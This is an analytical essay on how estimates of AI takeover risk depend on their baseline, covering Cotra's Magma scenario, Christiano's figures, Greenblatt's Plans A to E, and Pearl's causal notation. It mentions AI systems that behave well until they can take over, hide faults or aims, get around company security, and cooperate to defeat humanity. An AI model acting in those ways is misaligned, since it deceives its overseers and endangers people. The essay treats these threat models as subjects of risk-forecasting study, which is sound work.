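It may seem pointless to work out what follows from assumptions one doesn't believe. Anyone can predict crashes by assuming that no driver steers or brakes. If real companies will be more careful than Magma, we may learn nothing about them from what happens to Magma.

Part of Cotra's answer is that a company needs little more than naive safety to bring a product to market. A model that insults customers or deletes their files is hard to sell, so the company will fix those faults. But it could still sell a model that behaves well only until it can take over. It also seemed to her that many researchers did not think a takeover was likely, even under her assumptions. People who see no special danger in racing ahead have little reason to hold back, so if many people disbelieve her claim, that could help make its assumptions true.

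She also suspects that a race may actually happen. If enormously powerful AI is possible, she expects somebody to pursue it, perhaps an authoritarian government, and everyone else to feel pressure to get there first. The least cautious developers would then be ahead, and their safety effort would be the one that mattered. Chalmers heard similar reasoning at West Point, where he discussed with cadets and staff whether the US government might try to prevent AI of human level or above. They agreed that it wouldn't, because that would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

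How much one reckless developer matters depends on what the others have built. Alex enters a world that AI has not yet changed very much. If careful developers already had trustworthy systems of similar ability, Alex would face opponents that are absent from the story. Chalmers thinks a singularity may well be inevitable if the first machine smarter than any human greatly values creating still smarter ones. If other such machines come before it, he thinks they may be able to control it. Karnofsky is very nervous about relying on such a balance alone, since AI systems with different aims might cooperate to defeat humanity and then divide up the world. Even so, the argument that somebody will race ahead is strongest if the most reckless developer is also the most advanced.

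The assumption of naive safety also gets harder to believe as the scenario progresses. Magma sticks to the obvious precautions even if it catches Alex planning violence or getting around the company's security. Real people might well stop at that point, though Cotra and Karnofsky both doubt it. Each time developers penalized bad behaviour, they would see less of it, and many people would take that as progress. By then the models might also be helping to cure diseases and giving the leading companies and countries a drastic advantage, so stopping would mean giving up a lot. If Cotra and Karnofsky are right, people could keep making Magma's mistake while believing they had learned from it. But if they are wrong, a bad enough scare would end the conditions under which Cotra expects a takeover. Her claim about those conditions would still be true, but it would no longer describe what people were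 doing.

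## Which efforts are left out: the choice of baseline

Cotra says which precautions her claim leaves out. Many people who say that AI would lead to catastrophe "without intervention" don't say which interventions they mean. The word could cover a company stopping its chatbot from lying to customers, a legislature passing a law on AI, or a charity paying for safety research. A speaker might mean to leave out all of these or only the law.

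A claim's baseline is the level of countermeasures it holds fixed. The table lists six baselines, roughly ordered by how much they leave out, with four kinds of progress that may or may not continue under each.

| Baseline | Companies fix faults that hurt sales | Safety research grows | Governments pass new AI laws | Developers adopt safer ways to build AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effort by anyone, ever | No | No | No | No |
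| Ordinary commercial safety work only | Yes | No | No | Only if it helps sales |
| No new policy | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Today's effort held fixed | Yes | No | No | Yes, at today's pace |
| Today's techniques held fixed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| One group's contribution removed | Yes | Yes, without that group | Yes | Yes |

Only the baselines at the ends of this list can be ranked by how much effort they leave out. "No effort by anyone, ever" leaves out the most, and removing one group usually leaves out the least. The baselines in between leave out different kinds of effort. "No new policy" rules out a treaty but allows a breakthrough in how developers train AI, and holding techniques fixed does the reverse. Someone who expects researchers to solve the problem while governments do nothing would put the risk under "no new policy" close to their forecast, but might think the risk with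 today's techniques was far higher.

Cotra's "naive safety effort" is close to ordinary commercial safety work. Karnofsky has used a baseline more like today's effort held fixed. In his "minimal-dignity" future, the communities and research fields focused on misaligned AI barely grow in size or influence and produce no highly surprising insights. He thinks humanity would still have a nontrivial chance of avoiding a takeover. Existing researchers would keep working, so their results would still accumulate, and governments could pass AI laws for their own reasons.

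That view is compatible with Karnofsky's other claim, that disaster is more likely than not if developers make no specific attempt to prevent it, because the two claims have different baselines. It also explains why he prefers to talk about a "playbook" for reducing the risk instead of a plan. To him, a plan suggests that people will almost certainly fail unless they achieve several things. A playbook is a set of measures that can each improve the odds even if people neglect the others.

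### Christiano's four numbers

In 2023, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, published an estimate of 22% for the chance of an AI takeover. This combined a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans take over with a 7% chance that those systems don't, but build smarter ones that eventually do. A reader asked whether he was assuming that nobody would try to prevent a takeover. Christiano replied that these were all-things-considered estimates, which accounted for people doing their best.

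Another commenter wanted to separate the technical problem from how people would respond to it. This commenter put the chance of things going badly at 95% or more if AI governance was absent or mostly ineffective, because building transformative AI seemed somewhat easier than aligning it. Christiano was less pessimistic because he thought companies might solve the problem without any policy, either to make a good product or because their staff and leaders were modestly concerned. He suggested a 50% chance of takeover with no policy effort, compared with his 22% with realistic efforts.

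He then corrected himself, saying that the 50% was for systems that humans build, so it should be compared with 15%. His correction also changed the condition from no policy effort to no effort to avoid takeover, though he didn't remark on this. A company that makes its AI safer to improve the product is making no policy effort, but is arguably making an effort to avoid takeover.

Finally, Christiano considered what would happen if people went on making no effort indefinitely. He thought an eventual takeover was quite likely, perhaps 80 to 90%, as long as nothing else went wrong.

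| What takes over | Efforts to prevent it | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI that humans build | Realistic | 15% |
| AI that humans build | None | 50% |
| That AI, or smarter AI that it builds | Realistic | 22% |
| Any AI, eventually | None, indefinitely, with nothing else going wrong | 80–90% |

The correction makes the efforts seem more effective. Going from 50% to 22% would remove a little over half of the risk, while going from 50% to 15% removes 70% of it. Christiano warned that his numbers had "0.5 significant figures" and that he might answer the same question with 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another. But that imprecision doesn't explain the gap between 15% and 80–90%, which comes mostly from changing what people are assumed to do and for how long.

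Christiano also doubted that "no effort" was "a fully coherent counterfactual". He said the answer depended heavily on what the phrase meant, and that it was hard even to distinguish voluntary measures from government regulation.

It isn't clear how a baseline could leave out safety work but keep the products that depend on it. Researchers developed RLHF, for example, partly to make AI safer, and companies then used it to turn language models into products that follow instructions. If nobody tried to get AI systems to do what people want, the systems would be less dangerous in one respect, because hardly anyone would want to buy them.

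The assumption that no effort is made "indefinitely" is even stranger. AI systems would become more capable every year, and some would presumably misbehave in ways that cause financial losses or deaths, yet nobody would respond. To predict what would happen, we would first have to decide why people in this world behave so differently from real people. They might be unable to see the danger, or they might see it and not care, and the risk could differ between the two cases.

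"No policy" is easier to imagine, but it also leaves a lot to decide. One commenter pointed out that some companies would be careless even if others were careful, and asked whether a careful one would have to take drastic action to stop the rest. Christiano said it was unclear whether a mixture of cautious and incautious people would lead to a takeover. In his version, AI developers sell their systems to police forces and armies, which use them to enforce the law and win wars against rivals that also use AI. Governments pass few new laws against AI, and the developers don't become paramilitaries.

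Christiano's world without policy still has working police and armies, equipped with AI. If an AI system broke into a bank, it would be breaking existing laws, and other AI systems would help catch it. The world would be much more dangerous if "no policy effort whatsoever" meant that nobody enforced anything.

### When the condition is failure

The commenter who gave 95% then explained that they had assumed people would try some measures rather than have no policy at all, but that those measures would turn out to be insufficient or ineffective against whatever the actual risk was.

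That condition makes a high number almost unavoidable because it makes the claim nearly true by definition, like a claim about what happens "without adequate safety measures". The commenter chose 95% rather than 100% to allow for cases where the measures clearly weren't enough to prevent doom robustly, but humanity survived by luck. The 95% is therefore mainly an estimate of how rarely luck would save us.

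Suppose there are 100 possible futures. In 50 of them the problem is easy, and companies avoid an AI takeover just by making good products. In the other 50 the problem is hard, and only strong policy can reliably prevent a takeover. Governments adopt a strong enough policy in 30 of these hard futures and fail to in 20. Humanity gets lucky in 1 of those 20, and AI takes over in the other 19.

This person forecasts a takeover with 19% probability. If governments did nothing in any of the hard futures, and luck still saved humanity in 1 out of 20 of them, the probability would be 47.5%. But if the measures prove insufficient, the probability is 95%. That condition excludes all 50 easy futures, because no policy is needed in them and so any policy counts as sufficient.

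Now suppose a second, much more optimistic person thinks the problem is hard in only 10 of the 100 futures. Governments again do enough in three-fifths of those, and humanity again survives by luck in one-twentieth of the remaining hard cases.

| Probability of takeover | Hard in 50 futures of 100 | Hard in 10 futures of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 19% | 3.8% |
| With no policy | 47.5% | 9.5% |
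| If the measures tried prove insufficient | 95% | 95% |

These two people disagree by a factor of five about how dangerous AI is, but both answer "95%" to the commenter's question, so a listener can't tell from the answer which of them is speaking. Conversely, Christiano's 50% and the commenter's 95% could have come from people who agreed about everything.

Christiano saw that they disagreed. He said he had very little idea how real a problem takeover would be, and that nobody had yet persuaded him it was a very strong default. He added that someone confident that the problem was real and hard to fix might reasonably double his takeover probabilities. Doubling his 50% gives 100%, close to the commenter's 95%, and doubling his 22% gives 44%. Much of Christiano's 50% therefore seems to reflect his doubt about whether there is a hard problem at all.

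The commenter's reasons are much more informative than the 95%. The commenter was fairly confident that a small team would eventually be able to build superintelligence in secret without massive resources, and that aligning it would be dramatically harder than building it. With somewhat less confidence, the commenter believed that preventing catastrophe would then take massive and draconian interventions, and that the world wasn't on track to make them. A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others, for example by agreeing that draconian interventions would be needed but expecting a disaster to make them popular.

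Assuming that measures are insufficient also creates a practical problem, because nobody can be sure which measures are insufficient until afterwards. A government can choose whether to pass a licensing law, but not whether the law will be sufficient. To know what the law would achieve, it needs to estimate the risk with the law and without it, and both estimates have to include the chance that the law isn't needed.

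"Not enough" causes less trouble when it is part of the outcome people are asked to predict. In 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked roughly 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did not do enough technical safety research. Respondents had to predict whether research would fall short, so they could answer 1% if they thought the problem was easy or 90% if they thought it was hard and neglected.

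### Present techniques and future ones

Yudkowsky dislikes P(doom) partly because it leaves out what people do. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes him as writing that "you want action-conditional doom", meaning the risk given some course of action. He also complains that people with the same number may have wildly different ideas of how AI works. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think is both necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction.

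This reverses the usual counterfactual question, which is how much risk remains after a given set of countermeasures. The question here is which countermeasures would lead to survival. Answering it still requires choosing a baseline. The commenter 1a3orn asked whose policy Yudkowsky meant. It could be a treaty that the United Nations enforces, a rule from American regulators, or an idea that somehow enters the heads of the top 20 people at the top 20 AI companies. Another commenter asked whether "prevent" meant cutting the chance of extinction to 50%, 10%, 1% or zero.

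One reply to this was that people who want to fix a door find out what is wrong with it, rather than asking for the probability that a new hinge will work. That is reasonable for doors, but people know far more about doors than about superintelligence. Two people could both recommend a treaty even if one thought it would make survival almost certain and the other thought it would make survival only possible.

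*Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* also recommends separating "p(Doom) if we build superintelligence soon under present conditions using present techniques" from the all-things-considered probability. Its reason is that how hard superintelligence is to handle and how competently humanity will handle it are fairly different questions.

A commenter objected that developers will build superintelligence with whatever techniques exist at the time, not with present ones, and that much of the dispute is about whether those future techniques will be good enough. The answer to the proposed question could therefore drastically overestimate the real risk. The commenter didn't mind asking about situations riskier than the real one, but expected people to keep mistaking the answer for a forecast.

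The objection is right about forecasting, but how much the answer overestimates the risk depends on how soon superintelligence arrives. If it arrives in six months, developers will probably build it with methods close to today's, so assuming that techniques stay the same will make little difference. If it arrives in twenty years, the methods could be very different, though not necessarily safer. Developers may adopt a new method because it makes AI systems more capable, even if it also makes them harder to check. In that case, an answer that assumes present techniques would underestimate the risk.

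Present techniques may also be unable to produce superintelligence at all. Cotra deals with this by explicitly assuming that her training method scales far enough. Without such an assumption, "superintelligence built with present techniques" may be like "a jumbo jet built with the Wright brothers' techniques". We can't say how safe such a jet would be, because it wouldn't fly, and a version that did would involve techniques the Wrights didn't have.

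The blogger Bentham's Bulldog includes this baseline in a definition of "default" that a commenter quotes under *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. By that definition, catastrophic misalignment happens "by default" if it comes from building a superintelligence with roughly the methods developers use now.

The blogger's own estimates show how much can depend on the choice of baseline. They give a 70% chance that enough reinforcement learning will avoid catastrophic misalignment by default and, if it doesn't, a 70% chance that more sophisticated alignment methods will work. The chance of catastrophic misalignment is therefore 30% without those methods and 9% (30% of 30%) with them. A critic could quote the first figure and a supporter the second, and both would be reporting the blogger's view accurately.

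In the discussion of Yudkowsky's proposal, one commenter found it most useful to estimate the risk given both some facts about misalignment and some strategy for reducing the risk. One such fact is whether AI systems scheme, which means hiding their real aims until they can act on them. One possible strategy relies on a responsible company with a three-year lead over its rivals. This seems a better way to set up the question, because the forecaster states what is true of the technology and what people are doing about it. A reader then doesn't have to guess what the present-day conditions were supposed to include.

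### Taking one group away

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has used a much milder baseline. He estimated the risk from misaligned AI at about 1 in 10, assuming that longtermists took no action. Longtermists think we should give great weight to how our actions affect the far future, and they did much of the early work on AI risk.

In Shah's model, an important decision like the development of powerful AI attracts many people with different perspectives. Between them, they raise most of the relevant considerations, and the overall result is quite cautious. Longtermists are one of many groups arguing for more care than people would otherwise take. Shah also expected the machine-learning community to try to fix the problem as evidence of it accumulated. Most of the response would therefore remain without longtermists.

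A reader asked Christiano how much more pessimistic he would become if every alignment researcher quit tomorrow and nobody replaced them. He answered that his predictions depended mainly on how hard the alignment problem would turn out to be, and had little to do with any alignment research then under way. For example, he did not know whether AI systems would learn to deceive their developers, or whether training them to answer easy questions honestly would make them honest on hard ones. He also didn't know how much useful intellectual work AI systems would do before they were able to take over.

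That answer can fit with his estimate that realistic efforts cut the risk from 50% to 15%, because "efforts to avoid takeover" include the work of companies, governments and researchers who had not yet started on the problem in 2023. If their work accounts for most of the reduction, losing the current alignment researchers would raise the risk much less than losing every effort would. A donor deciding whether to support those researchers would want the smaller difference, since the gap between 50% and 15% would overstate the value of their work.

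Removing a group is easier to picture than removing all effort, since people do change careers, but one still has to specify when they leave. If everyone who worried about AI risk had gone into tennis in 2010, companies might have developed RLHF later or in a different form, whereas if they leave tomorrow, everyone else still has the results of their work. One also has to decide whether anyone else takes over that work. The tennis question settles this in part by assuming that no new alignment researchers arrive.

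Shah reports that Ord thinks it is clearer not to condition on anything, because it is usually unclear exactly what you are conditioning on. In conversation, though, Ord liked Shah's phrase "without action from longtermists".

Ord is right that a forecast doesn't need a baseline, because it includes whatever people actually do. Two forecasters who agree on what counts as a catastrophe, and by what date, are predicting the same event even if they have never discussed policy. By contrast, when Christiano and his commenter discussed what the risk would be without policy, they were still assuming different conditions after several messages.

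But Ord didn't entirely follow this advice, since he also gave the 1 in 3 figure for total risk under business as usual. That phrase is ambiguous. If spending on AI safety has been doubling every two years, business as usual could mean that spending stays at its current level or that it keeps doubling. After ten years, spending would be 32 times as high in the second case as in the first.

### Baselines that move

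Several common baselines depend on the date because they contain words like "today's", "current", "present" or "new". Karnofsky's minimal-dignity future has essentially no growth "from here", and "here" was 2023. A reader who counts from 2026 instead will imagine a different world.

Company safety policies are one example of what can change. In 2022, no leading AI company had published a policy that tied further development to tests for dangerous abilities. In 2023, Karnofsky was still asking readers to imagine one. Under his voluntary standard, a company whose AI seemed able to copy itself and survive on its own would not deploy it, or build a much larger one, without strong assurances about security and alignment. He imagined several top companies promising to follow it, after which others would find it awkward to refuse.

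Anthropic published a policy of broadly this kind in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Such policies are now normal at the leading Western companies, although they are mostly voluntary and companies can rewrite them. A claim about what would happen "without interventions not yet made" therefore includes these policies in its baseline if it is made in 2026, but would have excluded them in 2022.

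This can make an estimate change even when the person making it has learned nothing new about AI. Suppose a forecaster in 2022 thinks the risk of catastrophe is 60% with no countermeasures. One set of measures would cut it to 40%, and a second would then cut it to 20%. The forecaster expects people to adopt both, and by 2026 they have adopted the first.

| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with no countermeasures at all | 60% | 60% |
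| Risk with no further countermeasures | 60% | 40% |
| Forecast | 20% | 20% |

The risk "without further countermeasures" falls from 60% to 40% even though the forecaster's view of the technology hasn't changed and events have gone exactly as expected. If the forecaster reports only that risk, a reader may conclude that AI looks less dangerous than it used to. The risk would go back up if companies dropped their safety policies, even though the technology was the same.

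Cotra allows only precautions that she calls "basic" and "obvious", and what those words cover can shift in the same way. A test for deception that seemed ambitious in 2022 may seem obvious once every competitor runs it. A reader who interprets "obvious" by the standards of 2026 will picture companies that do considerably more than Magma did, and so will judge a claim that Cotra didn't make.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's question compared it to asking, in 1875, 1920, 1945 and 2025, what minimum policy would stop Germany from invading France in the next 50 years. The commenter argued that nobody could have guaranteed success and that even the definitions would be treacherous. But the date also changes how much remains to be done. In 2025, many people would say no new policy was needed, because the two countries had spent decades building shared institutions. They wouldn't mean that peace would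 have come without any policy.

The simplest remedy is to date the baseline, as in "if companies and governments had added no precautions after June 2023". The claim then keeps its meaning over time, but it becomes less useful for deciding what to do. A government in 2026 wants to know what its next law would add to the precautions already in force, which requires a new estimate of the risk under current conditions.

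## How the two probabilities are related

Anyone who estimates the risk under a stated baseline usually has a forecast too, and the two numbers constrain each other. A forecast averages the risk over everything people might do, including nothing. The risk without any effort is therefore part of the forecast, and it gets more weight the more likely people are to do nothing.

The rule behind this is the law of total probability. Suppose a forecaster lists the levels of effort the world might make, so that exactly one of them will turn out to be the actual one. Then

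P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | level 1) × P(level 1) + P(catastrophe | level 2) × P(level 2) + …

with one term for every level on the list. The forecast is the average of the risks at the different levels, weighted by how likely each level is. The 10% forecast in the treaty example is the same sum with two levels.

### Greenblatt's five plans

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published a list of this kind in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), which sorts futures by how much political will there is to keep AI systems from taking over. Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E, where there is almost no dedicated effort. A later post, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, puts the risk under Plan D at about 45%. The table uses invented risks for Plans B and C, and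 all the chances in its last column are also invented.

| Plan | What people do | Risk of AI takeover | Chance of the plan (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Countries cooperate closely and spend about ten years on safety while AI advances slowly | 7% | 10% |
| B | The US government secures one to three years of lead time for safety work | 15% (invented) | 15% |
| C | The leading company spends a lead of two to nine months on safety | 30% (invented) | 25% |
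| D | A small team inside a company works on safety with little computing power and little support | 45% | 40% |
| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | 75% | 10% |

Multiplying each risk by its chance and adding the results gives 0.7 + 2.25 + 7.5 + 18 + 7.5, or about 36%. This is close to Greenblatt's own forecast in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* with Shlegeris, where he puts the probability of a misaligned AI takeover at 35%, "just unconditional". Many other sets of weights would also give about 35%. Greenblatt puts the chance of any catastrophic outcome, including power grabs by people, at about 50%, but that figure isn't comparable to this sum because the risks in the table are for AI takeover only.

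The published risks for Plans D and E are both above 35%, so anyone who accepts them and also forecasts 35% must think the world has a fair chance of doing better than Plan D. Plan A carries a 7% risk and Plan D a 45% risk, so even if every better future were as safe as Plan A, that chance would have to be at least 26% (0.26 × 7% + 0.74 × 45% ≈ 35%). *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* describes Plan D as roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to put safety measures in place. A 35% forecast therefore already includes a real possibility that politics, or at least company policy, will improve.

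Greenblatt's figures also lead to different answers on the two readings. Takeover is less likely than not on the 35% forecast, but much more likely than not, at 75%, if almost nobody tries to prevent it.

A revised estimate for one plan can matter a great deal to someone choosing between plans while barely changing the forecast. In 2026 Greenblatt's figure for Plan A rose to about 19%, in the estimates that accompany the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. With the invented weights, this raises the forecast by just over one point, to about 37%, but the benefit of getting from Plan D to Plan A shrinks from 38 points to 26. *AI 2040* calls Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction", and anyone weighing that recommendation will care about the 26-point benefit.

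### Seeing no effort and removing it

It isn't obvious what kind of probability the 75% for Plan E is. Futures in which almost nobody tries to prevent a takeover may differ from other futures in more than the amount of effort. Perhaps nobody tries because AI systems turned out to be easy to control, or because progress was so fast that nobody had time.

For example, the streets that no fire engine visits on a given night have very little fire damage, because hardly any of them has a fire. The city would still have more fire damage if it stopped sending engines to fires.

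The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a notation for the difference. P(catastrophe | no effort) is the probability of catastrophe in the futures where people happen to make no effort. P(catastrophe | do(no effort)) is the probability if something removes the effort and leaves everything else that affects the danger as it was. The counterfactual reading needs this second probability, called the interventional probability.

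In Pearl's framework, a causal model is a set of equations, each of which gives the value of one variable from its causes. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl 2013) defines what would have happened had X taken the value x as the solution to the model when the equation for X is replaced with X = x and the other equations stay the same. In the fire example, the equation for fire engines is that they go wherever there is a fire. Looking at streets without engines leaves that equation in place, so the absence of an engine is evidence that there was no fire. If we delete the equation and keep the engines in the garage, they are absent whether or not there is a fire, so their absence is no evidence about fires.

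People are quite good at this distinction when they know which question they are answering. *Seeing Versus Doing* (Waldmann and Hagmayer, 2005) reports four experiments in which people learned a causal system only by observation. They then made different predictions depending on whether they believed an event had merely occurred or somebody had brought it about. A listener can't tell from the phrase "if no effort is made" which of these to imagine.

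Some researchers doubt that the do-question always has a definite answer. Hernán and Taubman argued that the effect of obesity on mortality is undefined, because the chance of dying depends on whether people change their weight by diet or by exercise. Pearl rejects this objection. His 2019 paper *On the Interpretation of do(x)* treats do(x) as an ideal intervention, which is meaningful even for variables that nobody can set directly, such as obesity or cholesterol.

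Christiano raises much the same objection when he doubts whether "no effort" is a coherent counterfactual, since the risk could depend on why people made no effort. Pearl's answer helps only if the forecaster says what the ideal intervention leaves unchanged. For AI, that would include how hard the systems are to align, how fast they improve and who is building them.

### Easy and hard futures

An invented example shows how far apart the two probabilities can be. Suppose there is a 40% chance that advanced AI is easy to make safe and a 60% chance that it is hard. If it is easy, the risk of catastrophe is 2% without a serious safety effort and 1% with one. If it is hard, the risk is 90% without the effort and 30% with it. People respond to signs of danger, so they make the effort in 10% of futures where making AI safe is easy and 90% of futures where it is hard.

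Out of 10,000 futures, this gives:

| | Easy, no effort | Easy, effort | Hard, no effort | Hard, effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futures | 3,600 | 400 | 600 | 5,400 |
| Risk | 2% | 1% | 90% | 30% |
| Catastrophes | 72 | 4 | 540 | 1,620 |

The forecast counts all the catastrophes, 2,236 out of 10,000, which is 22.4%.

Of the 4,200 futures in which people make no effort, 612 end in catastrophe, so the risk given no effort is 14.6%.

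To calculate the risk if the effort were removed, we keep all 10,000 futures and apply the no-effort risk to each. Catastrophe then occurs in 80 of the 4,000 easy futures and 5,400 of the 6,000 hard ones, for a total of 5,480, or 54.8%.

Removing the effort gives the highest figure because it takes help away from the 5,400 hard futures that were getting it. Observing that nobody made an effort gives the lowest because it suggests that AI was easy to make safe. The chance that it was hard falls from 60% to 600 out of 4,200, or about 14%. The forecast falls between them because it includes the hard futures that the observation mostly excludes, but people make the effort in most of those futures.

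Safety work reduces the risk in these futures. If people made the effort in every future, easy or hard, the risk of catastrophe would be 18.4%, a third of what it would be if nobody did. But where people made the effort, catastrophe followed 28% of the time (1,624 out of 5,800), about twice the rate where they didn't, so a naive analyst would conclude that safety work is harmful.

The order of the three numbers depends on which futures people make the effort in. They might make it mostly in the easy ones. If Cotra is right that training can teach a model to hide its faults, the most dangerous systems could look the safest, and people would relax when the risk was highest. Suppose, then, that people make the effort in 90% of easy futures and 10% of hard ones, with all the risks unchanged.

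| | Effort mostly in hard futures | Effort mostly in easy futures |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 22.4% | 50.8% |
| Risk given that people made no effort | 14.6% | 83.9% |
| Risk if something removed the effort | 54.8% | 54.8% |
| Risk if everyone made the effort | 18.4% | 18.4% |

Observing no effort is now very bad news, and it has the highest figure of all. The bottom two rows haven't changed, because they depend only on how dangerous AI is and how much effort helps.

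This affects how to read Greenblatt's plans. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* presents the drop from 45% under Plan D to 7% under Plan A as an estimate of how much political will can reduce the risk. That is correct if the figures are interventional. If they instead describe the futures in which each plan comes about, part of the drop may have other causes. Countries that agree on Plan A may have unusually competent governments or slower AI progress, and either would lower the risk even without the plan. Or they may have agreed because something frightened them, in which case the 7% reflects a harder problem than average and the drop understates what the agreement achieves.

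To give the forecast, the weighted sum must use the probabilities given that each plan comes about. Using interventional probabilities instead can make the forecast badly wrong. In the first version of the example, people make the effort in 58% of futures, so this mistake would give 0.58 × 18.4% + 0.42 × 54.8%, or 33.7%, instead of the correct 22.4%.

### When a forecast sets a floor

In both columns of that table, the forecast is lower than the risk would be without the effort. A short calculation shows why.

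Let s stand for everything apart from effort that bears on the danger, such as whether AI is easy or hard to make safe. For each possible s, let p(s) be its probability and e(s) the chance that people make the effort. Let r₀(s) be the risk without the effort and r₁(s) the risk with it. Then

forecast = Σ p(s) × [(1 − e(s)) × r₀(s) + e(s) × r₁(s)]

risk with the effort removed = Σ p(s) × r₀(s)

where Σ means adding up over every possible s. Subtracting the forecast from the risk with the effort removed leaves

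difference = Σ p(s) × e(s) × [r₀(s) − r₁(s)].

The probabilities p(s) and e(s) can't be negative. If effort never raises the risk, r₀(s) − r₁(s) can't be negative either, so the forecast can't exceed the interventional probability. In the first version of the example, the forecast is lower by 0.04 × 1% + 0.54 × 60%, or about 32.4 percentage points, nearly all of it from hard futures.

Tian and Pearl obtained the same inequality by assuming monotonicity, which epidemiologists call "no prevention": exposure to a risk factor (here, going without safety effort) never protects anybody. This must hold in every individual case. In *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Watson and Beckers (2026) replace it with a weaker condition that allows for chance. The exposure must not lower the probability of harm in any underlying state, but it may sometimes improve an individual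 outcome. They show that the forecast must then lie between the two interventional probabilities. In the example, 22.4% lies between 18.4% and 54.8%.

Anyone who forecasts catastrophe with a probability above one half, and thinks that effort never makes things worse, must therefore also put the counterfactual probability above one half. The reverse doesn't follow, since a counterfactual probability of 54.8% can accompany a forecast of 22.4%. Similarly, an optimist who thinks the risk would be only 10% if nobody made any effort can't forecast 30% unless they think the efforts do harm.

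The difference between the two numbers is how much risk people's efforts can be expected to remove. It is large when people are likely to try and their efforts are effective, as with the drivers at the bend and in Christiano's estimates, which fall from 50% to 15% for AI that humans build. If nothing anyone tries will work, or nobody will try, the two readings give the same probability.

The inequality applies to the risk when something removes the effort, but it can fail for the risk when we only observe that people made none. Suppose effort in hard futures cuts the risk from 90% only to 85%. In the first version of the example, the forecast is then 52.1%, while the risk with the effort removed is still 54.8% and the risk given that people made no effort is still 14.6%. A person with these beliefs could truthfully say that catastrophe is more likely than not, but that they would think it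 unlikely if they learned that nobody had tried to prevent it.

The baseline must also assume no more safety effort than the least people might actually make. Someone who accepts Greenblatt's figures and expects Plan D or Plan E with equal probability would forecast a 60% risk, the average of 45% and 75%, which is above the 45% risk under Plan D. If the baseline is today's effort held fixed and companies then abandon their safety policies, the forecast can be the higher of the two probabilities even though every safety measure works as its designers hoped.

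### Efforts that backfire

The assumption that effort never raises the risk is harder to defend. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* calls for more advocacy, but it also discusses Richard Ngo's objection that raising awareness without concrete proposals can contribute to a race and lead people to found new AI companies, as happened with OpenAI. The post partly accepts this objection but answers that advocates now have clear proposals to offer.

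International agreements might also backfire. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, considers the worry that if a deal to slow AI collapsed, the race that followed would be much faster and more dangerous than if there had been no deal. The reviewer doubts the premise that the speed of the race is a major cause of the risk. Protection also makes things worse in the scenario from Cappelen and colleagues, because a safety technology prevents the small disaster that would have led to a ban.

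If the collapse of a deal is as dangerous as feared, the inequality can reverse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the risk is 45% if no country signs a deal. A signed deal has an even chance of holding, which cuts the risk to 20%, or collapsing, which raises it to 90%. The risk with a deal is then 55%. If there is an 80% chance that countries sign, the forecast is 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 45%, or 53%. The forecast is therefore above 50%, even though the risk would be below 50% if no country signed.

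A few harmful efforts aren't enough to make the difference between the two probabilities negative. The difference is a sum over all the futures in which people make an effort, so it stays positive as long as the good outweighs the harm. In the first version of the easy-or-hard example, suppose that effort in easy futures made catastrophe certain. Only 400 of the 10,000 futures are easy ones where people make the effort, so the forecast would rise from 22.4% to 26.3%, far below the counterfactual probability of 54.8%.

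How the two probabilities compare also depends on what counts as a safety effort. If founding a safety-minded AI company counts, then the counterfactual world without safety efforts lacks the company and any racing it caused. If it doesn't count, the company stays in that world and raises the risk there. So two people could agree on the whole history of OpenAI and still disagree about whether safety efforts have backfired.

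### Patients with and without treatment

Doctors who predict illness face the same two questions, and they have better data. Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, point out that "a patient's risk" can mean the risk under usual care, in which some patients will start treatment later, or the risk if the patient never gets treatment. They call the first "ignore treatment", because it counts deaths whether or not the patient had been treated by then, and the second "hypothetical", because it concerns a world where the treatment doesn't exist.

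Their example is a 50-year-old with kidney failure who is starting dialysis. If transplants remain as available as in recent years, about 43% of such patients die within ten years. If nobody performed transplants, an estimated 59–62% would. So the forecast is that such a patient will probably survive ten years, although they probably wouldn't if there were no transplants.

Van Geloven and colleagues also estimate a 34% chance of dying before getting a transplant. The counterpart for AI would be the chance that catastrophe comes before a countermeasure, such as a treaty, is in force. This third probability depends on how quickly people act as well as whether they act.

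Confusing a patient's predicted risk with their risk without treatment can harm them. QRISK3, which predicts the risk of a heart attack or stroke over ten years, was built on records of people who weren't taking statins at the start, but some began taking them later. Its predictions are therefore lower than the risk without statins. A doctor who mistakes the prediction for the risk without statins may decide that a patient doesn't need them, when the predicted risk is low partly because similar patients took them.

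Leaving out the treated patients doesn't solve the problem, because the people who go without treatment may be healthier or sicker than everyone else to begin with. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) lists restricting the data by treatment status among the "causal blind spots" of medical prediction. Reading the 14.6% in the easy-or-hard example as the risk with the effort removed is the same mistake.

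Forecasts under usual care are still useful. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, object to the claim that prediction models which ignore causes may be futile or even harmful. Such a model is meant to predict how likely an outcome is for a given person, which it can do without showing what would change the outcome. For example, the 43% forecast would help a patient decide whether to take out a long lease.

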